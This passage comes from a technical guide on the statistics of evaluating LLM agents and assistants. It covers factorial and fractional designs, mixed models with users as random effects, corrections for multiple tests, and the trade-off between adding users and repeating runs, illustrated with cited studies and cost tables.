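In the last case, memory has an effect only when combined with planning, so its average effect of 0.05 is inaccurate for the assistant both with and without planning.

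Agent features could plausibly interact this strongly, for example when one feature depends on the other's output or when both supply the same information. Sengupta's results include examples of both patterns. The largest interaction changed a component's benefit by 0.024, and the two components had main effects of 0.051 and 0.037, so Gelman's assumption of one half was roughly right. However, the gate had almost no main effect and an interaction of 0.023 with another component.

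The multiple also depends on what the interaction is compared with. If the team compares it with memory's effect with planning off, which takes 126 users to detect, an interaction half that size needs eight times as many users. The blog Data Colada similarly calculates that a researcher who has shown an effect with 100 people needs 800 in a follow-up study to show that another factor reduces it by 70%. In the running example, a 70% reduction of memory's effect is an interaction of 0.035, which takes 513 users and about eight times as many runs as the original paired test.

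Gelman's calculation is for separate people. In a within-subject design, a user's lasting response to memory is the same with planning on and off, so it cancels when the team subtracts one difference from the other. Only run noise remains, with a variance of 0.064. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 then takes 201 users, 2.6 times the 76 needed for the main effects in that case.

Rescaling the interaction does not change the number of users needed. Yates defined the interaction as half the difference of differences, which gives it the same standard error as a main effect but also halves the effect to detect. Gelman limits the rule to conventional estimates and to the goal of statistical power. It does not apply in general to Bayesian methods that pull uncertain estimates towards zero.

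If memory has a significant effect only with planning off, or only with planning on, that does not establish an interaction, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant. In the peas experiment, the response to nitrogen was significant only without potash, yet the difference between the two responses was not significant. Data Colada lists inferring an interaction from such separate tests among the reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies appear to succeed.

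### Fractional factorials

The number of cells doubles with each added feature, so running every user through all of them soon becomes too expensive. A fractional factorial design tests only a selected part of the cells, but it confounds some effects, which means that they cannot be estimated separately.

Suppose the team adds a third feature, web search, and runs only four of the eight cells: memory alone, planning alone, search alone, and all three together. To estimate the main effect of memory, it compares the two cells with memory to the two without:

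½[(memory alone + all three) − (planning alone + search alone)]

Planning and search are either both off or both on in the cells on the left, while exactly one of them is on in the cells on the right, so the same formula also measures the interaction between them. If search helps by 0.05 more when planning is on, the estimated effect of memory will be 0.025 too high. Adding users would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

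Statisticians grade such designs by resolution. As *Discrete choice experiments* explains, a resolution III design, like this one, confounds main effects with two-factor interactions. A resolution IV design does not, but it confounds two-factor interactions with one another. A resolution V design confounds main effects and two-factor interactions only with interactions among three or more factors.

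*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) used a resolution IV design to test four components of a coding agent in eight cells instead of sixteen. It rejected one-at-a-time tests because they miss components that help only in combination. The eight cells give clear main effects, but they cannot separate the interaction between retrieval and the final validity check from the interaction between memory and the validator that the agent can call while it works.

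Sengupta's design uses 16 of the 32 possible combinations and has resolution V, so it confounds each main effect with a four-factor interaction and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor interaction. Sengupta trained each of the 16 combinations twice, but points out that repetition measures the noise without separating confounded effects. Separating them would require training some of the omitted combinations.

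Confounding is acceptable if the higher-order interactions are small. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested six changes to the feedback that clinicians receive, using 32 of the 64 possible combinations. It relied on the sparsity-of-effects principle, which holds that main effects and low-order interactions usually dominate. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, an HIV care trial protocol, based its use of 16 of 32 combinations on a theoretical model with no sizeable three-way or four-way interactions. Agent developers rarely have such a model, so a team should at least avoid resolution III when two features might depend on each other.

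Whether a fractional design saves runs depends on how much responses differ by cell. If they do differ, the precision of a main effect depends on the total number of runs, so halving the number of cells each user goes through doubles the number of users needed. With five features, 8 users in all 32 cells and 16 users in 16 cells both make 256 runs. If responses are stable, the extra runs in the full factorial reduce noise that is already small. The half fraction then needs 38 users and 608 runs ($91), compared with 32 users and 1,024 runs ($128) for the full factorial.

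Fractional factorial designs can also work with some cells missing. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but database problems and limits on model calls reduced this to 167. The remaining runs were still enough to estimate all 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions, with less power for one factor that had lost a level.

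### Mixed models with users as random effects

With complete data, the simplest analysis is to compute a contrast for each user and run a one-sample t test on the contrasts. The contrasts vary between users because of run noise and any stable differences in how users respond, so the standard error is correct whether the design needed 63 users or 76.

A mixed model serves the same purpose when some scores are missing or the design is more complicated. As in the running example, it divides each score into a condition effect, a user effect, a user-by-condition effect and run noise.

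The condition effects are fixed because the team chose these conditions and wants to compare them. The user effects are random because the users are a sample from a larger population. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a model of this kind, with questions in place of users, to extend Miller's paired and clustered standard errors from two language models to any number. For two models and complete data, its test agrees exactly with Miller's paired test.

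The random effects have to match the design. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with a random effect for each subject category but none for each question, and got a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding the question effect lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from the paired test. The corresponding mistake in a user evaluation is to include a random effect for each type of user, such as newcomers and regulars, but none for each individual user.

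Leaving out the user-by-condition effect has the opposite result when users have several runs per condition. Suppose the team makes five runs per user with memory and five without. A model with only a user effect treats differences in how users respond to memory as independent noise in each run, so its standard error is about 29% too small. A nominal 5% test would then have a false-positive rate of about 16%. The equivalent safeguard in a factorial design is to let the effects of memory and planning vary by user (random slopes).

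Many analysts code a feature as 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. In a model with an interaction, the coefficient for memory is then its effect with planning off, not its main effect. In a simulation with 1,000 data points in Gelman's 2018 post, this coding raised the standard error from 0.63 to 0.89. Coding the features as −½ and +½ gives the contrasts in the table above.

Mixed models can also analyze designs in which some factors vary within users and others cannot. If memory leaves traces that the team cannot erase, the team can assign memory to half the users and still run every user with planning on and off. Yates calls this a split-plot design, after field trials in which farmers sow one variety on a whole plot and vary the fertilizer on parts of it. In the running example, with responses that differ by cell, the main effect of memory would need 504 users, while the main effect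 of planning would need only 126.

A statistical model cannot make up for a very small sample. *The Personalization Paradox* (Movidi and Russell, 2025) reports a significant interaction from a mixed model fitted to ten configurations of a student-advising system, but all ten configurations answered the same 12 questions.

### Correcting for several tests

A 2×2 design allows three tests, one for each main effect and one for the interaction. If none of the effects exists and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is about 14%.

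The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, each uses a threshold of 1.67%, and testing the main effects takes 84 users instead of 63. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Comparing every cell with every other requires more users, because four cells form six pairs and each comparison uses only two of a user's four runs. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a difference of 0.05 between any two cells takes 194 users. A team that wants to measure the effects of the features, not rank the four versions, should therefore specify its contrasts in advance.

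Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found that uncorrected tests of all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six models to 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test of whether the models differ. Tukey's method, which is designed for all pairwise comparisons, can follow if every model has a score on every question and the questions are not clustered. Otherwise, the Holm or Bonferroni correction is safer.

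Fractional designs with many features need stricter significance thresholds. Sengupta tested 15 contrasts with the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, so an effect had to exceed about 3.3 standard errors to count as significant. Six of the ten interactions did, partly because noise between training runs was very low, which will seldom be the case in agent evaluations.

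Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects easier to miss, so it is not always the right choice. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that used a looser threshold of 10% for each component of a therapy, because its purpose was to select components and the researchers did not want to discard an effective one too early. A team that is screening features for further work could reason the same way and test 50 users. A team that would announce whichever effect turned out to be significant, whether memory, planning or their interaction, should plan for 84 users.

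## Repeated-run measurements: more users or more runs per user

Every sample size so far assumes one run per user under each condition. A team can also repeat each run and average the scores, which reduces run noise without adding users. Whether repeats are worth paying for depends on how much a new user costs and how much of the variation in users' results comes from run noise.

### The best number of runs per condition

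Suppose the team compares memory on with memory off, with planning off in both, and makes R runs per user under each condition. Averaging R runs divides the run noise by R but does not reduce the user-by-condition variance. As in Miller's sample-size formula, the variance of one user's difference is therefore:

2 × (user-by-condition variance + run noise/R)

The number of users needed is proportional to this variance, and each user costs the set-up plus the runs. The total cost is therefore proportional to:

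(user-by-condition variance + run noise/R) × (set-up cost + conditions × cost per run × R)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, two of which do not contain R. Of the others, user-by-condition variance × conditions × cost per run × R grows with R, while run noise × set-up cost/R shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

R* = √(set-up cost × run noise / (conditions × cost per run × user-by-condition variance))

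In the running example, this is √(0.80 × 0.016/(2 × 0.10 × 0.004)) = 4. The table shows the cost of reaching 80% power with different numbers of runs.

| Runs per condition | Users | Total runs | Cost with $0.80 set-up | Cost with free set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 252 | $126 | $25 |
| 2 | 76 | 304 | $91 | $30 |
| 4 | 51 | 408 | $82 | $41 |
| 8 | 38 | 608 | $91 | $61 |

A design with four runs per user in each condition costs 35% less than a design with one, and most of that saving comes from the second run. Even with unlimited runs, the team would need 26 users, because users differ in how they respond to memory.

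If set-up is free, one run per user is cheapest, however noisy the agent is. A run with a new user then costs no more than a repeat run with an existing user, and adding users averages out differences in how people respond as well as run noise. In the running example, a second run per user lowers the total cost only when set-up costs more than $0.10 per user.

Expensive set-up can justify many more runs per user. In the memory system that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit priced, one set-up cost about as much as 33 queries, for which the formula gives about 8 runs per condition with the running example's variances. R* rises from 4 to 5.7 if every condition needs its own $0.80 set-up, as when comparing rival memory systems. It falls to 2.8 if all four cells of the 2×2 test share one set-up, because each repeat then takes four runs.

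A rough value of R* is good enough. Three, four and five runs per user all cost $82 or $83. If the user-by-condition variance were 0.016 instead of 0.004, the best number would be two runs, and a team that used four would pay only 11% more for the same power.

Plans with few users and many runs per user have a lower projected cost, but they lose more power if that variance, which is hard to estimate, is larger than assumed. If it turns out to be 0.016, testing 51 users with four runs per condition gives 43% power instead of 80%, while testing 126 users with one run per condition gives 60%.

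### How much agents vary from run to run

The largest set of repeated agent runs comes from software engineering. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Each of the twelve configurations attempted the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, one agent solved 28.8% of the issues in its worst run and 32.4% in its best.

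The standard deviation between passes was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues used this value in the formula for two separate groups, replacing users with passes. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 7.85 × 2 × 1.5²/2², or about 9 passes per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Since each pass covers 500 issues, comparing two agents requires 9,000 attempts to detect a difference of 2 points and 36,000 to detect a difference of 1 point.

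These plans depend on a standard deviation that is itself uncertain, because it was estimated from only ten totals. Wang recommends computing the variance between runs separately for each question and then averaging over questions. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five totals has about 500 times the variance of this averaged estimate. A team with several runs per user can do the same by computing the variance between runs for each user and averaging over users.

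The October 2026 version of Wang's study also separates run noise from lasting differences between questions, using millions of individual results. When two models answer the same questions, run noise usually contributes more to the variance of their difference than the questions do. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from run noise is typically more than twice that from the choice of questions, so the variance is more than four times as large. The variance ratio in the running example is exactly four (0.016 to 0.004).

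The ratio was much higher when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from run noise was about six times that from the choice of issues. With one attempt per issue, the difference between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five successive versions of the model from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. It would have risen to about 3.8 if run noise had been the only source of error.

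Wang therefore recommends averaging for most controlled experiments. This is consistent with the result for free set-up, because a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so repeats are often the only way to get more data from it. A team with thousands of unused logged histories can add users instead.

Wang's results all come from questions with correct answers, and Bjarnason and colleagues studied software issues. Neither measured how differently people respond to a feature such as memory. User-by-condition variance could be larger for a personal assistant, since a remembered preference may help one person and mislead another. This would favour more users over more runs per user.

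Repeated runs are also necessary when the evaluation is meant to measure consistency. One of the agents in the software study solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A team that wants to know whether an assistant is dependable for each user has to run it several times per user, regardless of the number of runs the formula gives.

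### These users or users like them

A team that tests memory with 50 users may want to know whether memory helps those 50 people or the wider population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

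For the 50 people alone, run noise is the only source of error, so the variance of the average difference is 2 × 0.016/(50 × R). For the population, the team has to add 2 × 0.004/50, because another 50 people would respond differently. In the running example, the minimum detectable effects (MDEs) are:

| Runs per condition | MDE for these 50 users | MDE for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
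| 4 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.035 |

With enough runs per user, the team can detect any difference for the 50 users, but it needs more users to detect a difference smaller than 0.035 in the population.

Wang illustrates the limit with two models that each give the same answer every time they are asked the same question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them on those questions would produce the same scores, so there is no run noise. A different set of 100 questions could still easily reverse the order, because the number each model gets right varies by about five from one set to another.

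The 9 and 36 passes calculated by Bjarnason and colleagues are for the fixed set of 500 issues. Their data give an idea of what the calculation leaves out. One agent solved 34.9% of the issues, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. A right-or-wrong score with that average has a variance of 0.227, of which run noise makes up about 0.113. The rest is due to some issues being harder than others, and it adds another 1.5 points of standard error if the 500 issues stand for a larger population. Averaging ten passes lowers the error from run noise to about 0.5 points but leaves the error from the choice of issues at 1.5. (A comparison of two agents on the same issues cancels much of this second error, but not all of it.)

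In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied the extreme case of a single task. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their measure of prediction quality, while the six pairings' averages lay within 0.0095 of one another. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

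Even then, the ranking would apply only to this task and this data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. More runs could not have revealed this, because every run was scored on flights from the same year.

Treating repeated runs as independent evidence about the population leads to false positives, as happens in the mixed model without a user-by-condition effect. With 50 users and 16 runs per user in each condition, a test that accounts only for run noise would give a significant result about 38% of the time even when memory has no average effect.

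Sometimes an evaluation only needs to support conclusions about a fixed set of questions or users. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. A company might also build an assistant for 40 named clients, or check every week that an update has not made things worse for the same 50 test users. The team should then leave out the user-by-condition variance and can make up for a small number of users with more runs, but a claim about future customers needs more users.

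### Three ways to spend the same budget

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off directly by comparing three ways to divide the same number of tokens. Their agent answers factual questions by running four searches, then having a language model write an answer from five of the documents found. They compared a version that uses earlier results to plan later searches with one that plans without seeing any results. The score, from 0 to 100, is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

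The experiment has three levels. A trajectory is one complete round of searching for a question, and a read is one answer written from the documents that a trajectory found. With Q questions, T trajectories per question and R reads per trajectory, the variance of the average difference between the two versions is approximately:

V = σ²(Q)/Q + σ²(T)/(Q × T) + σ²(R)/(Q × T × R)

Here σ²(Q) is the variance of the true differences between questions, which is analogous to the variance in how users respond. Run noise has variance σ²(T) from searching and σ²(R) from writing the answer. More reads reduce only the last term, more trajectories reduce the last two, and more questions reduce all three.

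| Emphasis | Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Tokens (millions) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 446 | 2 | 1 | 34.20 | 1.03 |
| More reads | 174 | 2 | 5 | 34.14 | 1.54 |
| More trajectories | 298 | 3 | 1 | 34.39 | 1.18 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than that of the design with five reads, and 12.6% lower than that of the design with three trajectories. To match its precision, the five-read design would need about 2.2 times as many tokens, and the three-trajectory design about 1.3 times as many.

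The experiment was still too small to reliably detect the effect being tested. With 446 questions, using earlier results raised the score by an estimated 1.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 3.65. The standard error of 1.03 gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.9 points. The minimum detectable effect for the five-read design would be 4.3 points.

The result agrees with the allocation formula, because a new question in this experiment has no set-up cost. Reads differ because a team must run a round of searching before it can make any, so the planning tokens work like a set-up cost and repeated reads could in principle be worthwhile. Ning and colleagues checked this with two DeepSeek models. For the smaller one, Flash, one read was clearly more efficient than two, as the variance multiplied by the tokens used was 26% lower. For the larger one, Pro, two reads did better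 in one of the tests, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was more efficient.

The ranking is less clear in dollars than in tokens. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, and search engines may charge per request. The design with the most questions sent 5,435 distinct search requests, compared with 5,041 for the three-trajectory design and 2,128 for the five-read design.

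Ning and colleagues compared designs by multiplying each one's variance by its cost. Adding questions was still more cost-effective than adding trajectories when searches were free or cost up to $1 per thousand. With free searches, the three-trajectory design would have cost 1.31 times as much for the same precision (95% interval 1.05 to 1.61).

For the five-read design, the ratio was 1.01 when searches were free (interval 0.62 to 1.40) and fell towards 0.88 as search prices rose. Its variance was 2.2 times as large, so a ratio of 1.01 means that its bill from the model provider was less than half as large, probably because repeated reads send the same documents again at the cached price. The interval includes 1 at every search price, so it is unclear whether more questions or more reads give better value for money. Ning and colleagues did not run designs with equal dollar budgets, and their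 evidence comes from one comparison on two sets of questions.

If the runs for one user share a long history that the provider has cached, a repeat may cost much less than the first run. The price of an extra run in the cost equation should therefore come from an actual bill, not from a token count.

### Planning from a pilot

The allocation formula requires separate values for run noise and user-by-condition variance. A pilot can separate them only if it has at least two runs per user under each condition, and the estimate of user-by-condition variance must be corrected for run noise. In the running example, users' average differences from two runs per condition have a variance of 0.024. The remaining run noise accounts for 0.016 of this, so the variance of users' true differences is only 0.008. A team that didn't subtract the noise would overestimate that variance threefold. Wang found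 that without such a correction, estimates on MATH500 were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions and five answers to each.

The corrected estimate is often imprecise too, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. With 30 pilot users and two runs per condition, its standard error is about 0.007, when the true value is 0.008. In about one in ten such pilots, the estimate would be zero or negative, and the formula would then give an unlimited number of runs.

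Ning and colleagues ran into this problem. With two trajectories for each of 48 questions, they attributed 69.5% of the variance of a single result to questions and 16.5% to trajectories. With five trajectories for each of the same questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. The allocation formula would give more than twice as many trajectories using the second pair of shares.

They also tested how well an earlier study of 96 questions, with two trajectories and five reads each, could predict the standard errors of the three designs. One forecast used the full variance formula. The other took the variance per question from the earlier study and assumed that only the number of questions mattered.

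| Design | Measured standard error | Forecast from the full formula | Forecast from the number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 questions | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| 174 questions, five reads | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 298 questions, three trajectories | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

The simple forecast was within 3.5% of the measured values and the full formula within 4.0%. The full formula did no better at predicting results for three, four or five trajectories. Ning and colleagues calculated both after the experiment, but with variances fixed beforehand. On the 48 questions with one read, going from one trajectory to five lowered the standard error from 4.21 to 2.83 points. Five times as many questions would have lowered it to about 1.9.

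The simplest plan is therefore to choose the number of runs first, from rough values, and to use that number in the pilot. The team can then put the variance of the pilot users' differences directly into the sample-size formula, without separating it into its sources. In the running example, a pilot with one run per condition would estimate the variance of 0.040 that leads to 126 users, and a pilot with four runs would estimate the variance of 0.016 that leads to 51. If the team changes the number of runs after the pilot, it has to separate the sources of variance after all, and a pilot with two runs per condition is a weak basis for doing so.

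### Lowering the temperature

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so its answers should not vary. This could remove run noise without extra runs, but it has three drawbacks.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise. For the six agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between passes was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero, no lower for any of them than at the usual temperature. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which grow over a long task. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

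Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. One of the agents solved 31.4% of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If a team tests an agent at zero and releases it at a higher temperature, the test results may not reflect the performance users will get.

More consistent answers do not necessarily make a comparison more precise. Ning and colleagues gave the model that writes the answers the same documents at temperature zero and at a higher temperature. Repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time at temperature zero and 14.3% at the higher temperature, but the standard error of the comparison between search methods was almost the same, at 2.38 and 2.36 points respectively.

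Wang's measurements suggest why. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise contributed more variance than differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total variance hardly changed. A model that gets a question right half of the time at a high temperature may always get it right, or always get it wrong, at a low one, so variation between runs becomes variation between questions.

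Suppose the same happened in the running example, and all of the run noise became user-by-condition variance. The total would stay at 0.020 per score, so the team would still need 126 users with one run per condition. It would also need 126 users with four runs, because repeats would no longer reduce the variance.

### Why some studies recommend many responses per item

Research on human ratings seems to point in both directions. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators rate every translation system's version of each of 181 documents, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more repeatable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

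Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached the opposite conclusion for some measures. They simulated two models that rate comments for toxicity or offensiveness, and compared the models' ratings with simulated human ratings. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 responses per comment could detect the better model more reliably than collecting fewer responses on more comments. With 1,000 comments, their main measure needed at least 25 responses per comment.

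This result depends on the measure, because high run noise cannot explain it alone. Homan and colleagues averaged a model's responses to each comment, averaged the human responses, and took the absolute distance between the two. Noise increases this distance whether it pushes the average up or down, so it does not cancel out over many comments. If the score is instead a simple average and a new item costs no more than a repeat, repeats are never better than new items, even when one model has the same advantage on every item.

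For example, suppose model A agrees with people on average and model B's ratings are 0.1 too high. Suppose also that single responses from the models and from people have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one response each, the expected distance is 0.339 for A and 0.348 for B, a gap of 0.009. With 25 responses each, the distances are 0.068 and 0.110, a gap of 0.042. Collecting more responses widens the expected gap between the models, but adding more comments does not.

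When Homan and colleagues counted only how often each model came closer to the human average, more comments with fewer responses per comment worked better. A small change in the distances rarely changes which model is closer, so reducing the noise helps less.

The studies also measured different things. Riley and colleagues measured how often a repeated study would confirm a ranking. To compare one rating per document fairly with two, they drew new documents for each simulated study, which made differences between documents a source of noise. Rating more documents reduces that noise, but rating the same document twice does not. Homan and colleagues measured how well a model matches the whole range of human opinion on each comment, and a single response gives little information about that range.

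Evaluations of agents that serve users ordinarily use an average score per user, which favours adding users over adding runs unless set-up is expensive. A team needs many runs per user if its measure compares averages or distributions within each user, such as how closely the spread of a simulated persona's answers matches the spread of a real group's answers.

The people who give the ratings are also a sample. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the fact that the same person usually rates many items. On a set of toxic comments, this raised the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the measure and the dataset.

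The same problem arises when a few people grade all of an agent's runs. Some may be stricter than others, and adding users or runs does not average out these differences if the graders stay the same. Giving all of a user's runs, under every condition, to the same grader partly solves this, because the grader's strictness cancels out when the conditions are compared. Riley and colleagues found that having one translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the repeatability of rankings for English to German, compared with assigning the versions at random.

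## Subsampling and simulation studies: how few users are enough

The sample sizes so far come from formulas and assumed variances. Researchers can also check a sample size by scoring a large set of users once, drawing many smaller sets from it and seeing how much the results change. Or they can simulate scores with a known true effect and count how often a test gets the answer wrong.

### Drawing small samples from 982 users

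*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models infer people's interests from the short videos they watched, liked or skipped. A model scores well if the history supports the interests it lists and if it finds most of the interests that any tested model could find. The researchers scored the models on 982 users, then drew 50 random samples of users at each of several sizes and ranked the models again in every sample.

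Rankings from samples of 10 users had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. The correlation rose to 0.99 with 100 users and 1.00 with 200 or more. The standard deviation of a model's score across samples fell from 2.9 percentage points with 10 users to 0.7 with 100, roughly in line with 1/√n. Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that 25 to 100 users are enough to rank models and 100 to 200 are enough to estimate their scores to within one percentage point.

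These figures are somewhat optimistic. Each sample is part of the set it is compared with, so at 982 users the correlation must be 1 and the standard deviation 0. A new set of 982 users would still give slightly different scores, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The users are also synthetic. Each one combines the records of at least ten people with similar interests, and the dataset leaves out people with little activity, so these users probably differ less than real people do. Among 593 real users in the same study, the best model's scores ranged from 0 to over 80 points.

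*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a similar experiment with eight prompts for sorting support tickets. In 43% of random samples of 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was not the best one. A test corrected for multiple comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of samples of 20 and 97% of samples of 80. The 97% figure is also optimistic, because samples of 80 drawn from only 120 tickets overlap heavily.

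### A stable ranking does not mean a detectable difference

Rank correlations are high when the systems are very different. In the running example, a paired comparison with 20 users has a standard error of 0.045. If two assistants' true averages differ by 0.30, a comparison with 20 users will rank them correctly practically every time. If they differ by 0.05, the order will be right 87% of the time, but the paired test will have only about 20% power. If they do not differ at all, one will probably still rank first by chance.

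The models in GISTBench had median scores from 14 to 68 points. Even a small sample of users can distinguish the highest-scoring models from the lowest, and misordering models in the middle hardly lowers the rank correlation. Swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.976 in a ranking of eight models, and to 0.991 in a ranking of eleven. An average correlation of 0.99 with 100 users is therefore compatible with frequent swaps.

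Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, were 0.6 points apart. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 1,000 users, even if the two models' scores had a within-user correlation of 0.5. The gap between two versions of one agent is closer to this than to the gap between the best and worst models.

Large question sets have the same limitation. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the average scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

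### What search-engine research found about topics

Researchers in information retrieval faced the same problem long before LLM agents existed. They compare search systems on a set of topics, each describing something a person wants to find, and 50 topics became a common number. Topics are like evaluation users because every system gets a score on each one and some are harder than others.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) compared systems on two separate sets of topics and counted how often the better system on one set was the worse system on the other. This is a stricter check than comparing a sample with the full set. They measured these error rates for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected, especially with few topics and small differences between systems. A team with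 400 scored users could run the same check on two random halves to see how well a result from 200 users carries over to 200 others.

Sanderson and Zobel (2005), in *Information Retrieval System Evaluation*, later found the t test more reliable than the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, and much more reliable than looking for a large percentage difference. They also recommended that assessors judge more topics in less detail. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Statistical Power in Retrieval Experimentation*, reached that recommendation too, by calculating power. It agrees with the preference for more users over more runs when set-up is cheap.

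Webber and colleagues also found that variance estimates from earlier experiments or small trials had wide margins of error, which made the required number of topics uncertain. Sakai (2016) turned these calculations into a planning method in *Topic Set Size Design*. It follows the same steps as the running example, except that the researcher can plan for a maximum confidence interval width instead of a target power.

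### Checking a sample of 500 users

In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) worked with a sample of users because a language model had to judge items recommended to each one. The full film dataset had 200,948 users and the book dataset had 53,424. They grouped users by the length of their rating histories and sampled each group in proportion to its size. They considered samples of 500 to 10,000 users, and 500 was enough to pass two checks.

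For the first check, Otero and Parapar ranked 31 recommender configurations using all users and again using the sample. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order. The correlation was about 0.95 or higher for both quality measures on films and for one of the two on books. For the other measure on books it was 0.83, so about 9% of pairs changed order. The smallest sample considered was 500 users, so the study doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough.

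The second check was that no configuration's score differed significantly between the sample and the full set. This does not show that the two are equivalent. A random sample has the same expected average as the set it comes from, so a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference about 5% of the time whether the sample has 50 users or 5,000. A biased sample is more likely to pass if it is small, because the test has less power to detect the bias.

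Showing equivalence requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual test declares two averages equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. Suppose the team in the running example wants to show that a sample's average for one condition is within 0.02 of the average for a very large user set. With 500 users, the interval extends 0.016 in each direction, so an unbiased sample passes 28% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,070 users.

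When the full set already has scores, the researcher can check more directly by drawing many samples from it and reporting how much the difference between two systems varies across samples. This also shows whether a gain of the expected size would stand out from that variation.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that some question-and-answer benchmarks can be made 100 to 200 times smaller without changing the ranking of models. One method cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. These reductions work because many questions are redundant and a small subset often accounts for most of the differences between models.

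For agent benchmarks, the article reports that the number of tasks can be reduced by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The reductions come from keeping tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails do not help rank the agents. Each remaining task is still a long, expensive run with its own noise, and results also depend on the software around the model. Agent benchmarks are also small, so a hundredfold reduction would leave one or two of τ-bench's 165 tasks.

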